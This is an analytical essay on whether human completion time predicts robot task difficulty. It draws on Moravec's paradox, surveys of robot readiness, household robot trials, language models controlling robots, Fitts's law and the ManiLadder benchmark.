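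*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* had already made a similar argument, but it blamed memory rather than researchers' interests, saying that people remember the surprising cases and forget the rest. The essay concludes that the true correlation between what is hard for people and what is hard for computers is probably close to zero, and it lists protein folding among the problems that are hard for both. That example was already out of date. A reader pointed out in a comment that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, by then made mistakes mainly on extremely hard cases. A task's place in the table can therefore change as AI improves.

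Narayanan argues that such changes show the paradox has no predictive power. People cited vision as a typical hard problem for AI until machines became good at it. He warns against taking comfort in how hard robotics looks today, because a similar breakthrough could come at any time. He also argues that reasoning was only ever easy for AI in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete. In January 2026 he still considered expert reasoning in open-ended fields such as law and science far from solved. That view is harder to defend now that models can finish software projects that take people about a working week. But running code shows whether it works, and Narayanan suggests that AI may reason well mainly where it can check its answers.

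Erdil's essay, written a year earlier, contains the best reply. He says that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are "at best weakly" related, and doesn't claim that one is the reverse of the other. But he denies that they are unrelated, because brains and artificial neural networks work in similar ways and evolution has hidden the connection. In December 2024 he predicted that AI would automate much of mathematics, software engineering and digital art before car repair, plumbing and surgery. Progress so far is consistent with that order, so the claim of "no predictive power" is too strong. But this is weak evidence for the evolutionary explanation, because the amount of data available for each task suggests much the same order.

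The selection problem is also smaller for a time scale than for a law about all tasks. If researchers draw tasks at random from a list of household chores before they know how robots perform on them, leaving out tic-tac-toe and stock prices does not matter, because the scale is only meant to cover chores. The office study by Mertens and colleagues came closest to this kind of sampling and found no sign of a reversal, but it included no physical work.

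### What each relation would mean for a time scale

The debate leaves three possible relations between human completion time and difficulty for machines. This table gives invented success rates for each, with a gap of 100 between software and robot work:

| Relation | One-minute task | Ten-minute task | 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| No relation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
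| Constant gap: software | 99% | 93% | 50% |
| Constant gap: robot | 50% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

If the reversal were complete, human completion time would still predict machine performance, but longer times would predict success instead of failure. The 50% point would mark the shortest task a machine can manage rather than the longest. This is implausible within a single kind of work. In the 19th century, William Shanks spent years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989, a computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months. The computer was far better at the task, but more digits meant more work for both.

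If human completion time were unrelated to how hard a task is for robots, timing people would be pointless. Researchers would have to measure each system's success rate on each kind of task, and a robot's record on one-minute jobs would not help predict how it would do on ten-minute ones.

If the gap between software and robots were constant, human completion time would measure difficulty within each group, but putting both on a single scale would require a conversion factor. Moravec's claim about computation fits this case best. He estimates that seeing takes a fixed number of instructions per second, so ten seconds of looking needs ten times as much computation as one second. Matching a second of human arithmetic needs far less, because people are so inefficient at it.

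A reader's comment on *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* describes how such a gap can look like a reversal. On a difficulty scale where each step is a factor of ten, people might find visual problems easy at level 8 and very hard at level 9, but symbolic problems easy at 0.5 and very hard at 1.5. A machine that reaches level 5 at both would solve every symbolic problem that people can and none of the visual ones. The order of difficulty within each domain is the same for people and machines, yet the machine seems to have exactly the opposite strengths. It would always succeed in one domain and always fail in the other, so it would have no measurable time horizon in either. A horizon can be measured only while the machine's ability lies within the range that people cover.

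A constant gap also requires the tasks within a domain to be reasonably alike, and "physical work" may be too broad a domain. Folding a towel and buttoning a shirt both take a person less than a minute. In 2025 Goldberg said robots were beginning to manage towel folding, but didn't expect one to button a shirt for a long time.

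## What robots can do with tasks that take people seconds or minutes

*Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research institute Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), covers five industrial tasks, six household chores and three navigation tasks. For each task, Rivière and Denain collected what they could find on success rates, speed, cost and transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. They wanted better evidence than videos, because a video of a robot folding a towel doesn't show how often the robot failed off camera or whether it could fold a different towel.

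They judged each task by whichever robot did it best and counted only robots that sense, decide and act without human control. That leaves out most industrial robots in use today, which follow a script or have a human operator.

### Five stages from research to routine use

Rivière and Denain placed each task at one of five stages:

| Stage | What robots have shown |
|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task |
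| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings |
| Pilot deployment | Real work, in a few places or under narrow conditions |
| Production deployment | Commercial work that is safe, good enough and worth the money |

A stage describes how ready robots are to do a job. It depends partly on the job's difficulty, but also on costs, safety requirements and how broadly the survey defined the task. Warehouse operators can arrange work so that a robot rarely encounters anything unexpected, which isn't possible in a home.

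### Getting around and picking things up

Navigation is the most mature of the three areas. Wheeled robots have delivered restaurant meals in parts of Japan for nearly two years, and delivery drones fly in a few American cities. The survey places food delivery at the pilot stage because each service covers only a small zone and wheeled robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. It places underwater inspection at the production stage. Small autonomous submarines film pipes and seabeds on dives of up to two hours, and Rivière and Denain infer from years of commercial use that they succeed well over 99% of the time.

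Robots also do some very short tasks reliably. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves items between storage compartments, including fragile items such as a bag of Skittles. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are more than 99% reliable, and possibly as much as 99.9%. The survey therefore rates picking and placing varied items as "production", although Vulcan works in an area closed to people and requests help with items it can't handle.

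Newer general-purpose models are starting to do the same work. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), a robot running a model from the company Physical Intelligence packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, or about one every 22 seconds. Grasping unfamiliar objects is no longer unusual. In 2025 the robot maker Figure reported in *Helix* that its humanoid robots could handle thousands of objects new to them.

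Some robots are better than people at a short physical task. Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) reports that a humanoid ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The sprinters had more trouble stopping, and AsiaOne's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) reports that they slammed into a thick mat a few meters past the finish line. The organizers also included a contest in connecting cables, which takes a person about as long as the sprint but is a much better test of whether a robot could do useful work.

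### Keys, cables and furniture

The survey rates inserting small objects, such as keys, as "significant limits in lab". Robots had used a key, put earphones into their charging case and laced a shoe, but no one had shown that they could do the same with a different lock, case or shoe. Success rates were also far below those in warehouses. Google DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot succeeded 70% of the time in an easy version of the task, after 2,000 demonstrations, and 40% of the time in a messy version, after 3,000.

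Connecting cables is at the same stage, but results vary more with the setting. One robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector with a 100% success rate. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs and reports 99% reliability at human speed. But no robot had tried Rivière and Denain's task, which was to connect three kinds of cable inside a cramped desktop computer so that it would start. A robot that reliably inserts one connector on a production line may therefore still be unable to do a similar few-minute job elsewhere.

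In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 everyday tasks for robots, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five categories. He expected the hardest to take a year or more, but a robot from Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, Holson says in the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence took a model already trained on many other robot tasks and trained it further on each new task, usually with less than nine hours of data. The average success rate was 52%. On average, the robot got 72% of the way through a task, which means many failed attempts were partly successful. A model with no previous robot experience never completed a task after the same extra training.

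Most of these tasks take people between a few seconds and a few minutes, and the average success rate of 52% is close to the level that defines a 50% time horizon. But a single average over such different tasks doesn't show whether success falls as human completion time rises. Two gold-medal tasks were impossible with the robot's grippers, regardless of the model. The robot couldn't turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up because its gripper was too wide to fit in the sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

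Holson awarded medals according to how hard he expected each task to be, and some of his predictions were wrong. He gave gold for using a key and silver for making a peanut butter sandwich, but Physical Intelligence thinks the sandwich is harder, since the robot has to scoop the peanut butter, spread it with the right force and then close the bread. The sandwich also takes a person longer, so human completion time would have predicted the difficulty of this pair better than Holson did.

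Holson still sees reliability as a bottleneck. He told Scientific American that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards more general skills seems to take ten times as much data. The Olympic results therefore don't change the survey's rating for keys, because that rating requires success with new keys.

Furniture assembly is a long task that robots can't do. The survey's version, building an IKEA dressing table from a kit the robot has not trained on, is still at the early research stage. In the closest attempt, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, positioned planks while a person did all the screwing. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles to make it easier to grip.

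### Laundry, dishes and unfamiliar homes

The survey rates folding basic laundry as "validated in lab". Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts, and 75% with harder items such as jeans. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. Those towels were much more alike than the clothes in a family's laundry.

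Laundry folding has probably moved up a stage since the survey. Two weeks after the survey appeared, Physical Intelligence and Weave Robotics described a laundry robot at a working cleaner's that ran without human help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon. That fits the survey's definition of a pilot. The 92% is not a success rate, because a robot can run without help and still fold badly.

The entire laundry process takes longer than any single step and is clearly harder for robots. In October 2026, Robohub said that no robot could reliably carry a basket to the machine, sort the clothes, wash and dry them, then fold and iron them.

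In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a humanoid unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen in four minutes, with no resets or human intervention. Rivière and Denain thought loading a dishwasher and cleaning countertops were each close to validation in the lab. But they put cleaning a whole kitchen a stage lower, because no robot had combined loading, putting things away and wiping. Figure's robots also hadn't handled forks and knives or been shown to work in a new kitchen.

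In its next large test, Figure tried its robots in homes that were new to them. In September 2026 its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without any new training. The robots, running a model called Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels.

*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), describes strict rules for the trials. To tidy a room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. It had to fold a towel and leave it in the basket, and to make a bed, it had to put the pillows in place and pull the cover up flat. Partial success counted as failure, as did any trial in which a person stepped in for safety. Helix 2.5 had practiced the same three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new.

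*Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng), reports that the robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, in what it describes as a blind evaluation. A second model completed only 9%. It had the same design and the same practice at the three chores, but had not first learned from Figure's large collection of data on human behavior. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, calls this progress but says a substantial gap remains before robots can do housework dependably.

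Scoring only whole tasks makes the improvement look larger than it would toy by toy. Suppose each model tidied rooms at its overall success rate, each room had 14 toys and each toy was an independent risk. The weaker model would then put away about 84% of individual toys correctly, and Helix 2.5 about 96%:

$$0.84^{14} \approx 0.09, \qquad 0.96^{14} \approx 0.56$$

Ord's half-life is based on this kind of chain of steps, which implies that Helix 2.5 would do better in a room with fewer toys. If a person needs a minute or two for each chore, a success rate of 56% suggests a 50% time horizon of about that length, close to Kwa's figure of two minutes for making coffee in late 2025. The comparison is loose because the 56% combines three chores that may differ greatly in difficulty.

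### Language models that control robots

Figure and Physical Intelligence train models specifically for robots. In 2026, researchers began testing whether general-purpose language models could control robots directly. These tests are useful here because the same model often tries many tasks under the same rules.

The testing company Artificial Analysis gave language models control of physical robot arms in October 2026, in a test called AA-Robotics. In November it introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, which uses a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models control the robot by writing and running code. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

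The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100.

Its success rate depended heavily on the task. It succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Like every other model, it also completed every navigation episode. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. On the other six, which include moving a chess piece, placing a box on a shelf and watering plants, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts.

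Dishes and laundry were much harder. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. A person can put a dish in a rack in about five seconds, and probably needs longer to play a melody or add on an abacus. So human completion time would rank the difficulty of some of these tasks in the wrong order, even for the same robot body and the same models.

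*机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports a similar contrast between two tasks that each take a person a few seconds. In a test on a real arm, GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

Language models nevertheless compete with specialized ones. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark for models that control robots, ahead of an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. But the model had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is too long for most robot tasks.

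Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the top language model completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. Playground, which rates robot models, projects that the share will reach nine in ten within a year if progress continues at the pace since September. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would reach about one in four.

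Progress on easier tasks is fast. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best models could do at least four times out of five rose from 25% in August 2026 to 43% in November. On precision tasks, models made no measurable progress in the year to August, then improved sharply. The survey's low ratings for keys and cables may therefore soon be out of date, though fitting one part onto a cart in simulation is still much easier than wiring a computer or building a dressing table.

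Poor results from language models don't always mean that a task is beyond robots in general. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that in a simulated test called RoboColiseum, four leading language models beat specialized robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialized model at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. Anthropic found that language models handle objects far better when they supervise a trained robot policy than when they control the arm directly. In the clearest case, Figure's specially trained humanoid could reload a dishwasher, while language models almost always failed to place a single dish.

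### Ranking eight tasks both ways

The survey offers a rough way to compare human completion time with difficulty. The table below lists eight of its tasks, from the quickest for people to the slowest, with the stage each had reached in February 2026. Rivière and Denain did not time people, so the human times are guesses. Tasks at the same stage share a rank.

| Task | Guessed human time | Rank by human time | Stage | Rank by readiness |
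|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a key in a lock and turn it | 5 seconds | 1 | Significant limits in lab | 5 |
| Pick and place a warehouse item | 10 seconds | 2 | Production | 1 |
| Fold an item of basic laundry | 30 seconds | 3 | Validated in lab | 4 |
| Connect three cables inside a PC | 3 minutes | 4 | Significant limits in lab | 5 |
| Deliver a meal 500 meters away | 10 minutes | 5 | Pilot | 3 |
| Clean a kitchen | 20 minutes | 6 | Significant limits in lab | 5 |
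| Inspect an underwater pipe | 60 minutes | 7 | Production | 1 |
| Assemble an IKEA dressing table | 90 minutes | 8 | Early research | 8 |

If human completion time ranked the tasks correctly, robots would be most ready for the tasks people finish fastest and least ready for those that take people longest. The eight tasks on this list make 28 pairs. In four pairs, both tasks are at the same stage of readiness. In ten of the other 24, robots are less ready for the task that people finish sooner. If human time and readiness were unrelated, there would be about 12 such pairs on average, so human time predicts readiness on this list only slightly better than chance.

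Eight of the ten inversions involve food delivery or underwater inspection, which take people a long time but robots do comparatively well. The other six tasks are all manipulation, in which the robot has to move or change objects by touching them. Only two of the 12 comparable pairs among these six are inversions, and both involve the key. Human completion time ranks the manipulation tasks quite well, and fails mainly when the list mixes manipulation with navigation.

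The number of inversions depends heavily on which tasks are on the list. Replacing the delivery and the inspection with two other tasks from the survey, tidying a bedroom (perhaps ten minutes, validated in lab) and cooking a simple meal (perhaps 30 minutes, early research), gives four inversions in 23 comparable pairs. The guessed times matter less. The table has one fewer inversion if using a key takes longer than picking up a warehouse item, and one more if a pipe inspection takes longer than building the dressing table. Moving laundry up to the pilot stage, as its later use at a cleaner's suggests, would also remove one inversion.

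Rivière and Denain's 14 tasks are enough to show that inversions exist, because no reasonable error in the guessed times could make turning a key take longer than inspecting a pipe. But the sample is too small to show how common inversions are, and it was not drawn at random from all physical work. Rivière and Denain chose the tasks for economic relevance, for skills that would be useful elsewhere and for the amount of evidence available.

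The ranking also compares different machines, whereas a time horizon describes a single system. An inspection submarine can't pick up a key, and Vulcan can't cross a street. The conditions differ too. Under the survey's criteria, the robot must handle keys it has not trained on, but a warehouse can adapt its layout to the robot. The key task may rank low partly because its test is stricter.

AA-Robotics-Sim avoids both problems because the same models attempt all ten tasks with the same simulated body and rules. If Artificial Analysis also timed people on those tasks, researchers could count inversions using measured success rates instead of stages. Ten tasks would still be too few to fit a reliable time horizon, but the comparison would be a fairer test of whether human completion time correctly ranks the tasks by difficulty for robots.

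## What makes a short physical task hard

A person can turn a key in about five seconds, but robots are less ready to do that than to inspect an underwater pipe for an hour. Human completion time reflects little of what makes such short tasks hard, because people handle the difficulty through touch, practice and small corrections they make as they move.

### Uncertain positions and contact forces

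To pick up an unfamiliar object, a robot must locate it, position its gripper and squeeze with a suitable force. Goldberg explains in *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet* that even a pair of cameras can't give a robot an exact map of its surroundings, and that a small error can make the gripper hit and break a wine glass. The arm also doesn't stop exactly where its controller directs it. Even if it did, the robot wouldn't know how slippery the glass was until it touched it.

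Contact makes small errors matter more. A gripper that is a millimeter off course in empty space stays a millimeter off, but when two rigid objects meet, the same error can decide whether one slides into the other or jams. Kim, Jayaraman and Posa (2026), in *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning*, regard this problem as typical of tasks with a lot of contact. The wrong force can also cause a failure that the robot can't undo. Voigt and Haddadin (2026), in *Models Matter*, had robot arms learn 22 insertion tasks by trial and error, mostly with real keys, plugs and sockets. When they let the learning program command larger forces, the arms damaged 26 objects with one algorithm and 31 with another.

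A person picking up an unfamiliar glass doesn't know how slippery it is, so they close their fingers until they feel the glass, then tighten their grip if it slips. They do this tightening while lifting, so it adds almost no time.

### The many shapes of cloth and rope

Six numbers describe where a rigid object is and which way it faces. *ClothCode* (2026) represents a garment as a mesh of about 6,000 points with three coordinates each, or about 18,000 numbers. Neighboring points have to stay close together, which rules out most combinations, but a dropped shirt can still land in a huge number of ways, and a camera captures only the top layer.

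*Learning to unfold cloth* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to keeping track of the cloth's shape while the robot handles it. Lifting the cloth off the table makes this harder because the fabric then swings in three dimensions. A robot can fold a flat shirt towards a fixed target shape, but to flatten a crumpled one it has to choose each pull according to the folds it finds.

People can straighten a crumpled shirt without working out its shape. They find the shoulders, lift and shake, and the fabric mostly falls into place under its own weight. This might add two or three seconds to the folding time, however the shirt landed.

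### Tight tolerances

For precise movements, a formula known as Fitts's law predicts how much time the difficulty adds for people:

$$T = a + b\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{2A}{W}\right)$$

Here *T* is the time a person needs to move to a target as fast as possible, *A* is the distance to the target, and *W* is the target's width, which sets the room for error. Researchers estimate the constants *a* and *b* from experiments. Halving *W* doubles the fraction, which raises the logarithm by one and the time by *b*, however wide the target was to begin with.

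*EEG correlates of Fitts's law during preparation for action* gives putting a key in a lock as an everyday example of this trade-off between speed and accuracy. In *On the Measurement of Movement Difficulty in the Standard Approach*, Guiard and Olafsdottir (2011) call the law an empirical rule of thumb and argue that *a* has no clear meaning, because no movement has zero difficulty. Their objection to *a* doesn't affect the comparison here, because *a* cancels out when only the width changes.

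Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, had 20 students move pins from one set of holes to another as fast as they could. The table gives his results for holes eight inches (20 cm) apart. The last column is not from Fitts. It is an illustration of how a simple robot might do at the same task:

| Hole wider than pin by | Human time per movement | Robot's chance of success (invented) |
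|---|---|---|
| 6.4 mm | 0.49 seconds | 99% |
| 3.2 mm | 0.56 seconds | 72% |
| 1.6 mm | 0.64 seconds | 27% |
| 0.8 mm | 0.83 seconds | 8% |

The three halvings added 0.07, 0.09 and 0.18 seconds. The increase was not quite constant, and the tightest fit took longer than the formula predicts. Together, the halvings reduced the room for error to an eighth but added only about a third of a second.

The imaginary robot aims at the center of the hole, misses by a random amount and can't correct itself by touch. Its error has a standard deviation *σ* of 1 mm in each of the two horizontal directions. The pin goes in if its center lands within *W*/2 of the center of the hole, which has the probability

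$$P = 1 - e^{-W^2/(8\sigma^2)}$$

At 3.2 mm, the exponent is −1.26 and the chance of success is 72%. From the loosest fit to the tightest, human time rises by 70%, while the robot's failure rate per second of human time rises more than 200-fold. All four versions of the task use the same pins and the same movement. Human completion time would rank them correctly but greatly understate how much they differ in difficulty for the robot.

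Real robots have to find a tight hole by touch. The gaps between peg and hole in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) are 0.02 to 0.1 mm, far smaller than the error in the robot's estimate of the hole's position. So the robot lowers the peg onto the plate, moves it until the tip catches the edge of the hole, and wiggles it in. But *From Reach to Insert* (2026) notes that once the peg makes contact, even a slight misalignment can produce enough friction to jam it.

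Voigt and Haddadin tested the effect of tolerance separately, using 3D-printed pegs and a learning program with little built-in knowledge of physics. With a gap of 2 mm, the program's success rate with a triangular peg varied between zero and 80% over 500 attempts, and it occasionally inserted a square or star-shaped peg. With a gap of 1 mm, it almost never inserted the square or the star. Judging by Fitts's results, the same change would slow a person by between a tenth and a fifth of a second.

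### Things the robot cannot see

The peg often hides the hole just when the robot needs to see it. Kim and colleagues studied this in a simulation where the hole was 3, 9 or 15 mm wider than the peg. They trained policies on human demonstrations and gave some policies extra information, such as an outline of the object in the gripper. Only the true position of the surfaces that were touching or about to touch clearly improved results at all three tolerances. A camera can't supply this information as a simulator can, and the benefit disappeared when a program estimated it from images.

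Insertion is hard partly because the robot is missing information, and a policy that moves badly may move well once it has that information. But hidden surfaces don't always matter. When Kim and colleagues had a simulated robot push a book into a gap on a shelf, most policies did about as well after the camera was moved 60 degrees to the side. They suspect that the neighboring books, which shifted as the robot pushed, gave the policies enough clues.

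Touch gives people information about things they can't see. In *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, volunteers moved eight pegs to and from a board with numbed fingers. The numbness changed how long their actions took and how hard they pressed. Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019), in *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture*, examined three people who had permanently lost sensation in their arms, all of whom reported difficulty with everyday manual tasks.

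Timing a person with bare hands may be an unfair way to measure how hard a task is for a robot with two rigid fingers and a camera, because the person has much better equipment. This problem hardly comes up with software, where METR generally gives people and AI agents the same tools. Timing the person in thick gloves, or while they operate the robot's own arm by teleoperation, would give a longer completion time and perhaps a better measure of the task's difficulty for the robot.

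### Coordinating two hands

Two arms holding the same box have to coordinate their movements. If one arm lags by a few millimeters, it twists the box or pulls it out of the other gripper. In *ManiLadder*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) made closing a box harder by placing it so that two arms had to turn it together before they could close it.

People usually finish a task faster with two hands than with one. Opening a jar takes far longer with one hand than with one hand holding the jar and the other twisting the lid. Human completion time can therefore fall as a task demands more coordination.

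More demonstrations don't always improve a robot's performance. Gao and colleagues trained one policy on 16 tasks with rigid objects, first with 20 demonstrations of each task and then with 200. Success rose from 31% to 53% on the tasks for one arm with a multi-fingered hand, but fell from 20% to 12% on those for two arms with simple grippers. Each figure covers only four tasks. The need to coordinate two arms explains at most part of the drop, because success on the tasks for two arms with multi-fingered hands rose from 12.5% to 29%.

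### Unfamiliar objects and rooms

A robot that can pick up one mug from one counter may fail with another mug on another counter. Li, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning*, point out that a task's possible object states, contacts and variations multiply until nobody can write rules for all of them. Ten mugs, ten counters, ten kinds of lighting and ten arrangements of clutter make 10,000 combinations. Food is even harder to handle because, as Goldberg says, every chicken breast is slightly different.

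A person in an unfamiliar kitchen might spend a few extra seconds looking for the right cupboard, but already knows how to pick up a mug. Their completion time doesn't include the decades of practice they've had with other mugs.

### Measuring difficulty without timing people

ManiLadder (Gao et al., November 2026) sorts 112 simulated tasks by how often a robot fails at them, without using human completion time. The tasks include hanging up a mug, folding a shirt, shaping clay and building a tent. They use one or two robot arms, with either grippers or multi-fingered hands. Each of the four difficulty levels has 28 tasks and the same mix of robots and of rigid and deformable objects.

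A fairly small policy serves as the measuring instrument. For each task, Gao and colleagues train it from camera images on 20 demonstrations, which a scripted program produces. They test it on 50 attempts at regular intervals during training, and its best success rate determines the level:

| Level | Success rate of the reference policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% to 100% |
| 2 | 24% to 58% |
| 3 | 6% to 22% |
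| 4 | 0% to 4% |

Gao and colleagues designed each task for a particular level and changed it if the success rate fell outside that level's range. Each task took about four rounds on average. They see this as evidence of a large gap between human intuition and measured difficulty. That is probably true, but the number of rounds exaggerates the gap. The range for Level 3 is only 16 percentage points wide, so a designer with good intuition could easily miss it, and chance can move a result based on 50 attempts by several points.

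To make hanging up a mug harder, Gao and colleagues varied the starting positions of the mug and the rack more widely. A person would hardly notice the difference, since reaching a little further adds only a fraction of a second.

The levels are stable for the reference policy. Gao and colleagues collected new demonstrations and retrained the policy three times, and on average 96% of the tasks stayed at the same level. They also built real versions of eight tasks and tested a policy of the same type on each one 50 times. It placed a pen in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, unfolded a shirt in 80% and 70%, hung up a mug in 40% and 44%, and built a tent in 0% of both. Unfolding a shirt probably takes a person longer than hanging up a mug, so this pair is likely an inversion in which the task with the deformable object is easier for the robot.

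### Did longer tasks fail more often?

Gao and colleagues gave each task a length score of 10 log *N* + *M*, where *N* is the number of time steps in the demonstration and *M* is the number of stages in the task. Success fell as the score rose, which they attribute to accumulating errors. This agrees with the idea behind Ord's half-life.

But the score depends on how a scripted robot does the task, not on human completion time, and a robot may need many slow steps for something a person does in one motion. Taking the logarithm reduces the effect of a slow script but doesn't remove it. If the logarithm is base 10, a script that takes twice as long adds three points, as much as three extra stages.

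Length mattered, but success also tended to fall as tasks scored higher for manipulation (sustained contact, coordination and strict precision) and for perception (small, crowded, partly covered or hidden objects). Success rates varied a good deal among tasks with similar scores, so none of these properties is enough to predict how hard a task is.

Higher levels contain longer and more precise tasks partly because Gao and colleagues made tasks longer, more precise or more complex to move them up a level. Tasks with several stages also score higher for both length and manipulation, so the two are difficult to separate. The results support the claim that length and precision can each make a task harder, but they don't show which matters more in ordinary housework.

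ManiLadder's average levels for different skills also need careful interpretation. Tasks that involve throwing, catching or hitting had an average level of 3.47, compared with 2.07 for tasks such as opening doors and pressing buttons. This fits the pattern that some very short tasks are hard for robots. But Gao and colleagues put equal numbers of deformable-object tasks at every level, and did the same with two-arm tasks, so both groups average exactly 2.5. ManiLadder therefore can't show whether cloth is generally harder than blocks.

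### The order changes with the system

Gao and colleagues tested two other systems on the same tasks. The first, π0.5, is a large policy that Physical Intelligence had already trained on other robot data. The second, GPT-6 Astra, wrote a program to control the robot for each task instead of controlling it directly. It could study the 20 demonstrations and make up to 20 practice attempts, and then the program had to work without further changes.

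Gao and colleagues compared the systems by rank correlation, which is 1 if two systems find the tasks hard in exactly the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The reference policy's original order had a correlation of 0.96 with its order after retraining, 0.83 with the order for π0.5, and 0.61 with the order for GPT-6 Astra. If they had used GPT-6 Astra to set the levels, only 61% of the tasks would have been at the same level.

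A task that is hard for one system can be easy for another. GPT-6 Astra's program stacked six blocks in every attempt, while neither trained policy did so more than 8% of the time. The program also succeeded in 84% of attempts at a two-arm task with a Rubik's cube, where the trained policies again reached at most 8%. But it did poorly at two tasks from lower levels, pushing a soccer ball and molding clay from one letter into another. GPT-6 Astra had extra practice and could read the positions of the robot's joints, so the comparison doesn't show that it is the better model.

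In the block task, too, the effect of adding steps depends on the system. If all six blocks were equally risky, a policy with 8% success would place each one correctly about 66% of the time, and every extra block would cut its chances by about a third. But a program that can place one block reliably can repeat the same instructions a little higher up, so six blocks are hardly more difficult than two.

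Voigt and Haddadin found an even simpler reversal by changing only how the arm was controlled. When the learning program commanded forces, it reached 82% success with a USB-A plug and 0% with one type of mains plug. When it commanded speeds, it reached 8% with the USB-A plug and 48% with the mains plug. Each setting had only three training runs, so the exact figures are rough, but the gaps are large.

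A person could insert any of the objects within seconds, but these programs' best success rate on each task ranged from less than 1% for one hex key to 100% for a smooth 3D-printed shape. Friction and parts that bend generally made success less likely, but no single property predicted which tasks would be hard. Another method from Voigt and Haddadin reached 100% on all 22 tasks after less than an hour of practice on each. It has the stages of an insertion built in, from approach to alignment to pushing, and has to learn only 33 settings, but it requires the socket's location. The programs that failed had only 500 attempts to learn from and were not among today's large robot models, so their results don't show what robots in general can do with a hex key.

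Human completion time ranks tasks in only one order of difficulty, and no single order can fit two systems well if the order of difficulty differs between them as much as it does between GPT-6 Astra and the reference policy. The method can handle two systems with different time horizons, because each horizon belongs to one system.

### Attained Level

Gao and colleagues summarize each system's results in a score called Attained Level. They first calculate what share of the tasks at each level *k* the system performs well enough:

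$$C_k = \frac{\text{number of tasks at level } k \text{ with a success rate of at least } \tau}{\text{number of tasks at level } k}$$

The threshold *τ* is 50% in the main version and 80% in a stricter one. The Attained Level is the highest level at which *C* is at least 0.8 both there and at every level below. With 28 tasks per level, this means passing at least 23. A system that passes 25 tasks at Level 1, 23 at Level 2 and ten at Level 3 has an Attained Level of 2. A system that passes fewer than 23 tasks at Level 1 scores zero, however well it does at higher levels.

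This is what happened to GPT-6 Astra. The published results for each group of tasks give these averages:

| | π0.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 75% | 67% |
| Level 2 | 41% | 46% |
| Level 3 | 16% | 26% |
| Level 4 | 2% | 10% |
| Attained Level (50% threshold) | 1 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra did better at three of the four levels but got the lower score. The small reference policy also scored 1, and all three systems scored 0 under the stricter threshold. Attained Level, like a time horizon, is based on the assumption that a system that can do hard tasks can also do easier ones, so it gives misleading results for a system that does better on some harder tasks than on easier ones.

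Attained Level avoids some of the problems of human completion time. Nobody has to time people or guess how long they would take, and a task that people finish in two seconds can be at Level 4 if robots fail at it. By design, the levels put the tasks in roughly the right order for the reference policy.

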